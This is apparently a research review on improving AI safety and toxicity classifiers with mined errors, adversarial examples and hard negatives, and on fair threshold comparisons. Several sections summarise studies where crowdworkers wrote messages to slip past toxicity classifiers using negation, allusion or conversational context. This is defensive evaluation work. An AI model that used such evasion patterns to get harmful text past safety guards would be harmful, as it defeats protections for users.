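The main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A group combines a label with another attribute, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. One of the four datasets, CivilComments, contains online comments in 16 overlapping groups (toxic and harmless comments for each of eight identities). With λ = 6, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.1%. A method that needs a group label for every training example reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.9%.

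#### What the first model got wrong

The first model trained on CivilComments must have classified nearly every comment as harmless, so its error set looks more like the full set of toxic comments than a list of shortcut failures. Toxic comments about each of the eight identities are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and harmless comments about them are almost absent. The published figures also imply that the error set contains about 11% of the training data, which matches the share of comments that are toxic. Counting the errors six times raises their share of the weighted data to a little over 40%.

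If so, giving the two labels equal weight should work just as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested this on the same four datasets, with 50 settings per method and five runs per setting. The worst-group accuracies in the two studies were:

| Dataset | Standard training, original study | Just Train Twice, original study | Standard training, later study | Just Train Twice, later study | Labels weighted equally, later study |
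|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 57.4% | 69.3% | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Language inference (MNLI) | 67.9% | 72.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 72.6% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 47.2% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 82.9% |

The later study still shows a gain on toxic comments, but equal weighting achieves it in about half the training time. The other three datasets no longer show a gain. For the two image datasets, this is mainly because standard training does much better in the later study.

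Equal weighting also makes clear that the gain is mostly in recall, since the worst group under standard training was toxic comments that mention Christians. The harmless comments about minorities that classifiers wrongly flag get almost no extra weight. The classifier with standard training flagged about 25% of the harmless comments that mention Black people. This rate may well have risen, but the final worst-group accuracy means it can't exceed 31%.

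The Waterbirds dataset fits the original idea better. Most of its waterbirds are pictured on water, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the error set. The particular mistakes hardly matter, though, because when Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Mining was useful because it located the neglected group, so a developer who already knows the group could collect examples of it directly.

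On the same dataset, the researchers compared using the first model's mistakes throughout training with periodically replacing them with the second model's current mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the fixed set, 77.1% when the set was replaced every 10 epochs (passes through the data), 72.1% when it was replaced every 20, and 88.6% when it was replaced every 50. The drop seems to come from updating too often, so these results aren't evidence against loops that train a classifier fully before collecting its errors again.

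#### The need for group labels

Just Train Twice doesn't use group labels in training, but it uses them to choose λ and the length of the first training run. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues found an average drop of 19.7 points across all four datasets, to 54.4%, which was below standard training (57.9%) and equal label weights (63.1%) under the same conditions.

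A safety team would therefore have to decide in advance which groups matter, such as harmless questions about weapons, and label some examples of each. It might not need many, because 119 labelled validation images were enough on Waterbirds. Later methods that also need these labels may use them better. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains most of a network on one part of the data and its final layer on another, and reports better results than Just Train Twice.

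### Fooling three models of rising strength

Just Train Twice reuses mistakes from existing training data. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) instead paid people to write questions that a model would answer wrongly, and repeated this with three models. The weakest was BiDAF, an older design without the extensive pretraining of the other two, BERT and RoBERTa. On SQuAD, a standard set of ordinary questions about short passages, F1 (here, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer) was 77.5 for BiDAF, 90.3 for BERT and 93.6 for RoBERTa.

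The team collected 10,000 training questions against each model and took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages for comparison. These are the F1 scores of RoBERTa after training on each set:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Questions that fooled BiDAF | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
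| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on the questions that fooled BiDAF lowers RoBERTa's score on SQuAD by 2.8 points, and the same experiment with BERT showed a drop of 2.1 points. Training on the questions that fooled RoBERTa itself lowers its score by 10.7 points, yet RoBERTa then scores only 1.1 points higher on the kind of questions that fooled it than it does after training on BiDAF's. On Natural Questions, which people asked without trying to fool a model, training on the BiDAF set even gives better results than training on ordinary SQuAD questions.

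This is probably because people can fool a weak model with fairly normal questions but need unusual ones to fool a strong model. The questions also became harder for people. Other workers could confirm the answers to 88% of the questions written against BiDAF but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa. The team checked only the validation and test questions this way, so the training set for the strongest model probably contains more faulty answers.

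Most of the damage disappears when ordinary data stays in the mixture. The team also trained RoBERTa on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, with and without one of the adversarial sets. It scored 86.3 on SQuAD without an adversarial set, and between 86.5 and 86.7 with each of the three. RoBERTa's own mistakes became slightly more useful than the others. Adding them raised its score on questions of that kind from 26.7 to 45.9, while adding BiDAF's mistakes raised it to 42.4. The choice of whose mistakes to use matters most when mistakes make up a large part of the training data.

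The capability of the model being trained also matters. BiDAF learned almost nothing from difficult questions. After training only on its own mistakes, it scored 20.9 on SQuAD, compared with 54.3 after training on ordinary questions. It also did worse on new questions of the kind that had fooled it (11.6 against 15.7). Very small safety classifiers could have the same problem, though most current ones start from pretrained models like BERT and RoBERTa.

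### People against toxicity classifiers

Researchers have also run such contests on classifiers much closer to today's guards. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would label as safe. The team collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier with them and repeated the process twice. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

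The workers could earn up to five points per session, with two attempts for each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.60 in the third. Swearing appeared in 18% of offensive messages written without a model to fool, but in less than 3% of those in any adversarial round. Workers instead used negation, figurative language and allusions that require knowledge of the world.

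For comparison, the team collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who weren't trying to fool a model. In both conditions they added nine safe chat messages for every offensive one. The F1 scores for the offensive class were:

| Test messages | Original classifier | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | With 3,000 ordinary offensive messages instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
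| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |

The zeros are by design, because each message had to fool the classifiers in question. Performance on earlier rounds stayed about the same. The small declines after round 3 mean little with only 100 offensive test messages per round. But F1 scores of about 60 on rounds 2 and 3 are still far from a full solution.

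Fixing new mistakes may bring back old ones. In the table, the classifier from after round 1 caught 22 of the 100 offensive test messages in round 3, though all 100 had fooled its successor. Some of this difference may be chance variation between training runs, but it's a reason to rerun older classifiers on new errors.

When the training sets contain equal numbers of offensive messages, classifiers trained on adversarial data do far better against people who try to evade them, but classifiers trained on ordinary data do better on the two ordinary tests. On the Wikipedia comments, the three adversarial rounds raised recall from 81.5% to 86.1% but lowered precision from 85.3% to 71.4%, producing about two and a half times as many false alarms. The workers had looked only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, and the safe messages in training came from friendly small talk, so the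 training data had no difficult examples of harmless messages.

The third-round classifier was also weak at detecting harm that depends on the conversation, which its training couldn't have fixed. When workers could reply to an existing conversation, their average score rose again to 2.89. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but harmful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" A classifier that judges each message separately can't detect the difference, and training it on mistakes collected from single messages doesn't teach it to use the context.

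#### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran a larger contest with 20 trained annotators, who wrote both hateful and harmless entries. The first RoBERTa classifier was trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. The four rounds added 11,157, 9,996, 9,950 and 10,152 entries, including those that failed to fool the classifier. From the second round on, half of the entries were versions of the other half, edited to flip the label. The annotators received a list of 22 known tricks in round 2 and took inspiration from real hate sites in rounds 3 and 4.

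The share of entries that the current classifier got wrong fell from 54.7% to 34.3%, then 27.8% and 27.7%. The last two numbers probably understate the progress, because the annotators were also getting better. Subtle abuse remained difficult, with 44.5% of the entries that expressed veiled hostility still getting through in the last round, against 18.3% of threats. The macro-F1 scores on the test portion of each round were:

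| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| The same, plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| The same, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 alone | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 4 alone | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

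Classifiers continued to do well on round 1 as long as its data remained in the training set. A classifier trained on round 4 data alone scored only 72.3 on round 1, so a developer who discards old mistakes can expect the classifier to repeat some of them.

Newer mistakes weren't necessarily better training data. Adding round 1 to the training data brought no improvement on round 4, while adding round 2 raised the score by about 14 points. A classifier trained on round 2 alone, with about 8,000 entries, scored within about a point of the best classifier on round 4 and 5 points above one trained on round 4's own data. Perhaps the list of tricks and the paired edits made round 2 more varied. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, and it has no comparison with the same number of ordinary entries.

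"Learning from the Worst" does show the value of including harmless entries in the training data. Round 1 was 65% hateful, and after training on it the classifier got 91% of the hateful cases in HateCheck right but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before. The later rounds were split evenly between hateful and harmless entries, and the final classifier got 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones right. HateCheck favors this classifier, however, because the tricks given to the annotators resemble the weaknesses it tests for.

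The labels became less certain as the contest went on. Agreement among annotators fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The entries had become subtler, so part of the difficulty in late rounds may come from how hate speech is defined.

### Why a model's own mistakes make a poor test

Developers often keep some of the collected mistakes as a test set. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues studied how this affects comparisons between models. They used four language datasets and 18 pretrained models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the texts and removed the test examples that these classifiers usually got right. The remaining examples were hard for that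 model in particular. They then ranked separately trained versions of all 18 models on each reduced test.

Almost every model fell several places in the rankings on the test made with its own pretrained version, and none rose. Part of the disorder in the rankings is noise, because all the models scored close to chance on the hardest tests. But noise alone would have moved some weak models up, so the tests seem unfair to the models used to make them. The team saw signs of the same effect in questions written by people. On the rounds of one inference dataset written to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored well below chance, while most other models scored about chance.

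A guard developer who builds a public benchmark from its own guard's errors puts that guard at a disadvantage against competitors. The benchmark also favours the guard's successor over the original. Bartolo and colleagues measured how large this bias can be by retraining their models on the same data with a different random starting point. The new BERT correctly answered 18.9% of the test questions that had fooled the old one, RoBERTa 16.1% and BiDAF 11.6%, though nothing about the models had improved. If a developer reports that a new guard fixes 15% of the old one's mistakes, the whole gain may therefore come from a different random starting point.

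Pooling the mistakes of several models would make the test fairer, but it wouldn't fix any problems with the labels. Phang and colleagues found that stronger models selected examples on which human annotators agreed less, and they couldn't tell whether the examples were difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled.

### When the classifier is replaced

A classifier's own mistakes take more work to find as it improves. Crowdworkers in *Beat the AI* spent about 9 minutes on a set of up to five questions against BiDAF and 11 to 12 minutes against BERT or RoBERTa. In Vidgen and colleagues' project, annotators wrote about 1.8 entries per model error in the first round and 3.6 in the last. With generators like DuoGuard's, there is no need to pay annotators to write examples, but each new classifier still requires another round of tuning and generation.

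Using a fixed, weaker model's mistakes costs less because the developer collects them once and can use them for every later classifier. They become less useful as models change, but more slowly as training data than as a test. RoBERTa, trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions, scored 64.3 on the questions that had fooled BiDAF, so switching models solved many of the old mistakes without any error mining. Adding those questions to RoBERTa's training data still improved its performance on its own failures by about four-fifths as much as adding its own mistakes did. The adversarial data in Wallace and colleagues' experiment also helped ALBERT, which nobody had tried to fool.

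It's unclear how far this applies to current guard models, many of which are much larger than the models in these experiments. If a large guard doesn't rely on the shortcuts that mislead a small classifier, it will learn nothing from most of the small one's mistakes, because it already classifies those examples correctly. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' results suggest this, since their largest student correctly passed most of the harmless prompts that a word-based classifier had flagged. But *HaloGuard 1.0*'s early classifier treated Chinese script as a sign of harm, so modern pretraining doesn't remove shortcuts that the safety data creates.

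A developer could use one labelled pool of texts to find out whose mistakes are most useful for training a particular guard. From that pool, the developer would collect equal numbers of mistakes made by a simple classifier, the previous guard and the current one, add each set to the same ordinary data, and train a copy of the new guard on each mixture. As a control, another copy would train on the ordinary data plus the same number of extra ordinary texts. The test texts should come from live traffic and from attacks on models outside the experiment, so that the test isn't built from the errors of any model in it.

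## Telling a better classifier from a shifted threshold

A retrained classifier may raise fewer false alarms only because it now gives every text a lower score. The developer could have got the same result without retraining by raising the old classifier's threshold. Retraining is more valuable if the classifier now ranks harmful texts above harmless ones that used to score higher. Many studies of error mining report F1 at the default threshold, which can rise in either case.

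### How data from one class moves every score

Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and gives a certain kind of prompt a score of 0.60. If its scores are accurate probabilities, 60 of every 100 such prompts in the training set are harmful. The developer then doubles the number of harmless prompts by adding more like those already in the set. There are now 80 harmless prompts of this kind for every 60 harmful ones, so the score falls to 60/140, or 0.43, and the classifier stops flagging these prompts.

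The same rule applies to any score q if one works with the odds, q / (1 − q):

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of harmful to harmless) / (old ratio of harmful to harmless)

Here the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75. For every text, z, the number that the classifier converts into a score, falls by the same 0.69, so the order of the texts doesn't change. The old classifier with a threshold of 0.67 would flag the same prompts as the new one. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* observes that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive, which fits this calculation.

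The rule assumes that only the shares of the two classes change and that the texts within each class stay the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. The rule also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident, so real scores will follow the rule only roughly.

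In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to predict ovarian cancer in 3,369 patients, of whom about 20% had a malignant tumour. With the original training data and a threshold of 0.5, the model caught about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. They then balanced the two classes in three ways: by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or generating artificial malignant ones. The models trained on balanced data caught far more cancers but raised more false alarms. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, had much the same effect. The balanced models and the original model with the lower threshold all caught between 69% and 75% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared between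 74% and 78% of the benign ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every model, so balancing had not made them better at ranking malignant tumours above benign ones.

Neural networks may behave differently because they also learn which features to use, and more data of either class could improve those features. Evidence on other kinds of model is mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, cites a comparison in which resampling appeared to improve how well some algorithms ranked cases but often left their predicted probabilities too high.

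*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) provides one fairly clean example from a guard model. It fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan. Two versions used about 1,170 harmful prompts each, one with an equal number of harmless prompts and the other with about 15,100. The extra harmless data lowered the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 0.2% and recall from 96.2% to 94.0%, in the direction the rule predicts. AUPRC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose from 0.950 to 0.970, so the ranking may also have improved. The test set was small, with 133 harmful prompts and roughly 530 harmless ones, so the changes amount to four fewer false alarms and three more misses.

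### What a threshold can't do

Hard negatives are supposed to change some scores and leave others unchanged. Imagine that a classifier gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.70 and a student's question about malware a score of 0.80. No threshold flags the harmful prompt without also flagging the question. Doubling the harmless data lowers the scores to 0.54 and 0.67, but the question still scores higher than the harmful prompt. If hard negatives instead lower the question's score to 0.40 and leave the harmful prompt at 0.70, a threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly.

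Adding hard negatives to the training data lowers the scores of the lookalikes. Because hard negatives are all harmless, it also raises the share of harmless examples, which lowers scores in general. A developer who sees fewer false alarms on lookalikes can't tell from that alone how much each effect contributed.

Chu and colleagues also tested examples close to the boundary. They had a language model turn safe prompts into unsafe ones, and after human checks they kept 633. The two versions in this comparison both had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the class ratio can't explain the difference between them:

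| Training data | Training prompts | False-positive rate | Recall | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without boundary examples | 1,078 | 1.7% | 97.7% | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| With boundary examples | 2,336 | 0.9% | 96.2% | 0.962 | 0.950 |

The second version of the guard, trained with the new examples, had a higher F1 than the first, but it caught slightly fewer harmful prompts and its AUPRC barely changed. Chu and colleagues suggest that the new examples help the guard distinguish safe from unsafe prompts, but raising the first version's threshold a little might have produced the same results. The second version was also trained on more than twice as much data, so even a real improvement might have come from the amount of data.

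A flat AUPRC doesn't rule out a useful improvement on some examples, though. If lookalikes make up only a small part of a test set, a classifier can rank them much better without changing the AUPRC much, because AUPRC averages over the whole set. To measure performance on lookalikes, a developer has to test the classifier on them separately.

### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

Comparing recall at a fixed false-positive rate, as Na did, separates the two effects because each classifier gets its own threshold. If training only moved every z by the same amount, the new threshold cancels the shift and recall stays the same. Recall rises if the classifier has become better at telling the two kinds of text apart.

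Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate can reverse their ranking. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a guard model with 8 billion parameters and ran it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning tended to improve accuracy at the default threshold, where the guard caught 76.9% of harmful texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. The guard's confidence rose as it wrote its reasoning, even when it was wrong. The same happened with a Llama model of the same size that had not been fine-tuned. It first gave one safe prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning. When wrongly flagged texts score as high as harmful ones, a threshold strict enough to remove the false positives also removes correct flags.

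A shared threshold of 0.5 isn't a fair substitute for a matched comparison. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest guards in its comparison, gave less reliable confidence scores than some others, so a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for each guard. Some guards can't be matched properly either. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left hardly any room to adjust the threshold.

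Developers also have to set the threshold again after every change to the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied simple guards that read a language model's internal activations. They kept each guard and its threshold fixed and replaced the language model with a later public version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 main comparisons. AUROC alone would not have revealed the rise, which a team tracking only false positives might have mistaken for a sign that the guard had become much worse. In the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, choosing a new threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target.

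The choice of harmless texts for setting the threshold matters too. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 calibration texts flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another when the request templates and source formats changed. A developer should therefore report the false-positive rate on every test set, even after matching the classifiers' rates on one of them. The calibration set also has to be large. A classifier whose true false-positive rate is 1% will usually flag between 2 and 11 of 600 harmless prompts, so two classifiers matched on that many prompts may still have different true rates.

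### A distillation study under the same test

We can apply these ideas to the study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, which reports enough detail to check. The team collected roughly 97,000 training prompts from 24 public datasets, some under licences that forbid commercial use, and labelled them with Llama Guard 3 8B in about eight hours. The test data was independent of Llama Guard. It combined five existing benchmarks, with their own labels, and 600 harmless prompts that the team had set aside before training. The team also removed exact copies of test prompts from the training data.

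To find out which parts of their method mattered, they changed one part at a time. These experiments used one of their smallest neural networks, with about 4 million parameters, and a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training):

| Version | Training prompts | Macro-F1, main test | Macro-F1, adversarial test | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
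| Full method | 75,022 | 0.422 | 0.534 | 16.7% | 48.7% |
| Without class weighting | 75,022 | 0.251 | 0.391 | 9.0% | 26.0% |
| Without corrections to the teacher's labels | 75,112 | 0.443 | 0.521 | 17.3% | 47.8% |
| With restricted-licence data | 97,354 | 0.427 | 0.528 | 19.3% | 50.0% |

#### Class weighting

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that class weighting is the only decisive ingredient. The method divides the number of prompts outside a category by the number in it, then multiplies the loss on that category's examples by the square root of the result, up to a maximum of 12. Self-harm, the rarest category, has roughly 1,300 prompts, so its weight is about 8. This works like adding seven copies of each self-harm prompt, so it multiplies the odds of a self-harm label by about 8 and raises a score of 0.11 to 0.50.

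Removing the weights lowered the false-positive rate by 7.7 percentage points and recall by 22.7. The researchers rightly say that the fall in false alarms is no improvement, because the classifier flags less of everything. But the same reasoning applies to the higher recall and macro-F1 with weighting. An unweighted classifier with a threshold of 0.11 for self-harm, and similarly low thresholds for other rare categories, might have done about as well. The study used 0.5 for every version because its development data contained no harmless prompts, so tuning on it would have lowered the thresholds with no penalty for false alarms.

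The published rates are weak evidence that weighting also improved the ranking. Cancelling 47% of the weighted classifier's flags at random would leave a recall of 26.0% and a false-positive rate of 8.9%, almost exactly what the unweighted classifier achieved. Raising the weighted classifier's threshold would normally work better than random cancellation, because it cancels the least certain flags first. The evidence is weak because the unweighted classifier's false-positive rate of 9.0%, measured on 600 harmless prompts, has a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

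#### Corrected labels and extra data

The researchers had found that their teacher repeatedly made two kinds of mistake. It overlooked personal information in a synthetic dataset that contains nothing else, and it sometimes labelled prompts as safe in two datasets that contain only harmful ones. Correcting these mistakes raised some scores slightly and lowered others slightly, which the researchers attributed to noise.

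This result is not evidence that correcting labels is useless. The corrections changed or removed about 1,950 prompts, or 2.6% of the training data, and 1,711 of those concern a single category. A benefit in that category could easily be too small to see in an average over seven categories.

Training with a single seed also makes small differences hard to interpret. The researchers computed confidence intervals for their main results by resampling the test prompts, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The study reports false-positive rates of 16.7% and 20.8% for two networks of the same type. If these networks differ only by chance, then chance alone can produce a larger difference than the 2.7-point rise that followed the addition of the restricted-licence data.

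*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), an image-recognition study, gives an idea of how much results can vary between runs. It repeated each version of its method with 30 seeds, and the main score had a standard deviation of 0.013 to 0.018. With a standard deviation of 0.015, a gap of 0.021 between two single runs would not be unusual, and 0.021 is the difference that the label corrections made on the main test.

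#### Fewer false alarms than the teacher

The study's student model, with half a billion parameters, raised fewer false alarms than the teacher that labelled its data, a model about 16 times larger. The student flagged 23 of the 600 harmless prompts (3.8%) and the teacher flagged 29 (4.8%). Their confidence intervals overlap a good deal, running from 2.3% to 5.3% for the student and from 3.2% to 6.5% for the teacher. The study claims that the intervals support the student's lead over both teachers it tested, but they support it only over the smaller teacher, which flagged 11.5%.

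Even a real difference might only reflect a higher threshold for flagging. The student caught 70.8% of the harmful prompts and the teacher 73.6%, so the student flagged fewer harmful prompts as well as fewer harmless ones. The harmless prompts also came from the same datasets as the student's training data, so familiarity with their style may have given it an advantage. The student comes remarkably close to the teacher for such a small model, but the evidence doesn't show that it is better at recognising harmless prompts.

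### How many prompts it takes to detect one point

How large would the test have to be? Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (this chance is the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false result when there is none. If each classifier reads its own sample of harmless prompts, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

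prompts, where p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates. For 3.8% and 4.8%, n is about 6,450, more than ten times the 600 in the study. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

Testing both classifiers on the same prompts is more efficient. Some harmless prompts are difficult for almost any classifier, and a sample that happens to contain many of them makes both classifiers look worse. With a shared sample, this cancels out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula, which subtracts

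2ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

from the part in square brackets. Here ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' false alarms. With a correlation of 0.5, about 3,240 shared prompts are enough. If every prompt that the student flags is also one that the teacher flags, the correlation is about 0.89 and the number falls to about 780. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many prompts as the unpaired formula (the median ratio was 2.15).

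The standard paired test for two classifiers is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain. It uses only the prompts on which exactly one classifier is right. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues publish the totals of 23 and 29 but not the overlap, and the answer depends on it. The last column below gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither classifier is really better:

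| Harmless prompts that both flag | Only the student flags | Only the teacher flags | Probability by chance (exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 8 | 14 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 23 | 29 | 0.49 |

The overlap is probably large because the student learned from the teacher's labels, but the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if the overlap is complete. Anyone with the two models' saved outputs could fill in the right row in a few minutes.

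A significant result from a small test can also be misleading. Card and colleagues point out that when a test has little power, significant differences tend to be exaggerated, because only an unusually large gap can reach significance.

These calculations assume that the prompts are unrelated, which is often untrue of safety tests built from paired prompts, rewrites and translations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The margin of error was 1.88 times what it would have been for 2,500 unrelated questions, and shrinking it to that size would take about 3.5 times as many questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the margin of error was 3.05 times what it would have been for unrelated questions.

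### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The experiment would extend the comparison of seed, error-based and ordinary data to the main kinds of difficult data. All the classifiers would be copies of one small model trained on the same shared data, and each group of copies would also get one of these additions:

- ordinary texts, drawn at random from the same source as the shared data
- texts that a classifier trained on the shared data gets wrong
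- texts that a much weaker classifier gets wrong
- harmless lookalikes, along with ordinary harmful texts
- counterfactual pairs

Another group would train on the shared data alone. Each addition would have the same number of texts, half of them harmful, so that the groups receiving additions have the same amount of data and the same class ratio. This is why the lookalikes are paired with ordinary harmful texts. The same people would check the labels in every group without knowing which group a text belongs to.

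The hard part is collecting enough errors of both kinds, especially when harmful texts are rare. On 100,000 texts, half of them harmful, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4% makes 5,000 misses and 2,000 false alarms, enough for a balanced set of 4,000 errors. On live traffic with 1% harmful prompts, finding 2,000 misses would take about 2 million labelled prompts. Comparing training sets of equal size ignores the cost of this labelling, so the researchers should also run a version of the experiment with equal spending on each set. They should repeat both versions with a small and a large amount of shared data, because in Wallace and colleagues' experiment adversarial data began to outperform ordinary data only after several rounds.

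Each group needs several training runs, each with a new random starting point and a fresh draw of the additional texts. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.015, as in the skin-lesion study, about nine runs per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.02 with 80% power. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 36 runs per group. With six groups, nine runs each means training 54 classifiers for every combination of budget rule and amount of shared data, which is feasible for models with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters.

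A text and everything derived from it, such as edits, rewrites and translations, must all go in either the training set or the test set. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a benchmark for working out which company owns which, likewise keeps each corporate family together. It also shows why harmless texts must not differ from harmful ones in irrelevant ways. In an early version, the correct pairs matched a subsidiary with a parent company, but the incorrect pairs matched two subsidiaries. A model reached an F1 of 88 on the hardest names by exploiting this difference, without learning anything about ownership.

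The classifiers would then take four separate tests:

1. Harmless lookalikes and the harmful texts they resemble, by writers who had no part in the training data.
2. Ordinary traffic, with at least several thousand harmless prompts and enough additional harmful ones to measure recall.
3. Harmful and harmless texts that mention identity groups, with a false-positive rate for each group.
4. Texts from sources that no classifier trained on, including new attacks on a model outside the experiment.

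The researchers would set one threshold for each classifier, giving a false-positive rate of 1% on a separate sample of ordinary traffic, and keep it for all four tests, because a product normally has to use one threshold for everyone. They would also report recall at matched false-positive rates within each test. Comparing four kinds of difficult data with ordinary data on four tests gives 16 comparisons. If these were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one false result at the 5% level would be 56%. The researchers should therefore name the most important comparisons in advance and correct the rest for multiple testing, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can do.

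Supporters of error mining would be right if, at the same false-positive rate, training on errors gave higher recall than training on ordinary texts, both on ordinary traffic and on unseen sources. A higher score only on new errors of the same kind would not be enough. The case would be strongest if the advantage held both for equal numbers of training texts and for equal spending. If the weaker classifier's errors gave the same result, that would support reusing old errors.

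The case for training on lookalikes and pairs is narrower, so it needs a narrower result. Compared with a classifier trained on ordinary data, one trained on lookalikes and pairs should flag fewer harmless lookalikes and catch as many of the harmful texts that resemble them, without losing recall on ordinary traffic.

Finding no significant difference would not be enough to support the sceptics, since a small or noisy experiment would produce that result anyway. They should say beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, for instance 1 point of recall. Their position would hold if the whole confidence interval for the difference between error-based and ordinary data lay within that margin, or if ordinary data gave better results.

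All the classifiers flag 1% of ordinary harmless traffic. If those trained on errors or pairs still flagged more harmless texts about particular groups than the one trained on ordinary data, the critics who expect new bias would be right. A higher threshold could reduce those false alarms, but it would also let through more harmful texts of other kinds.
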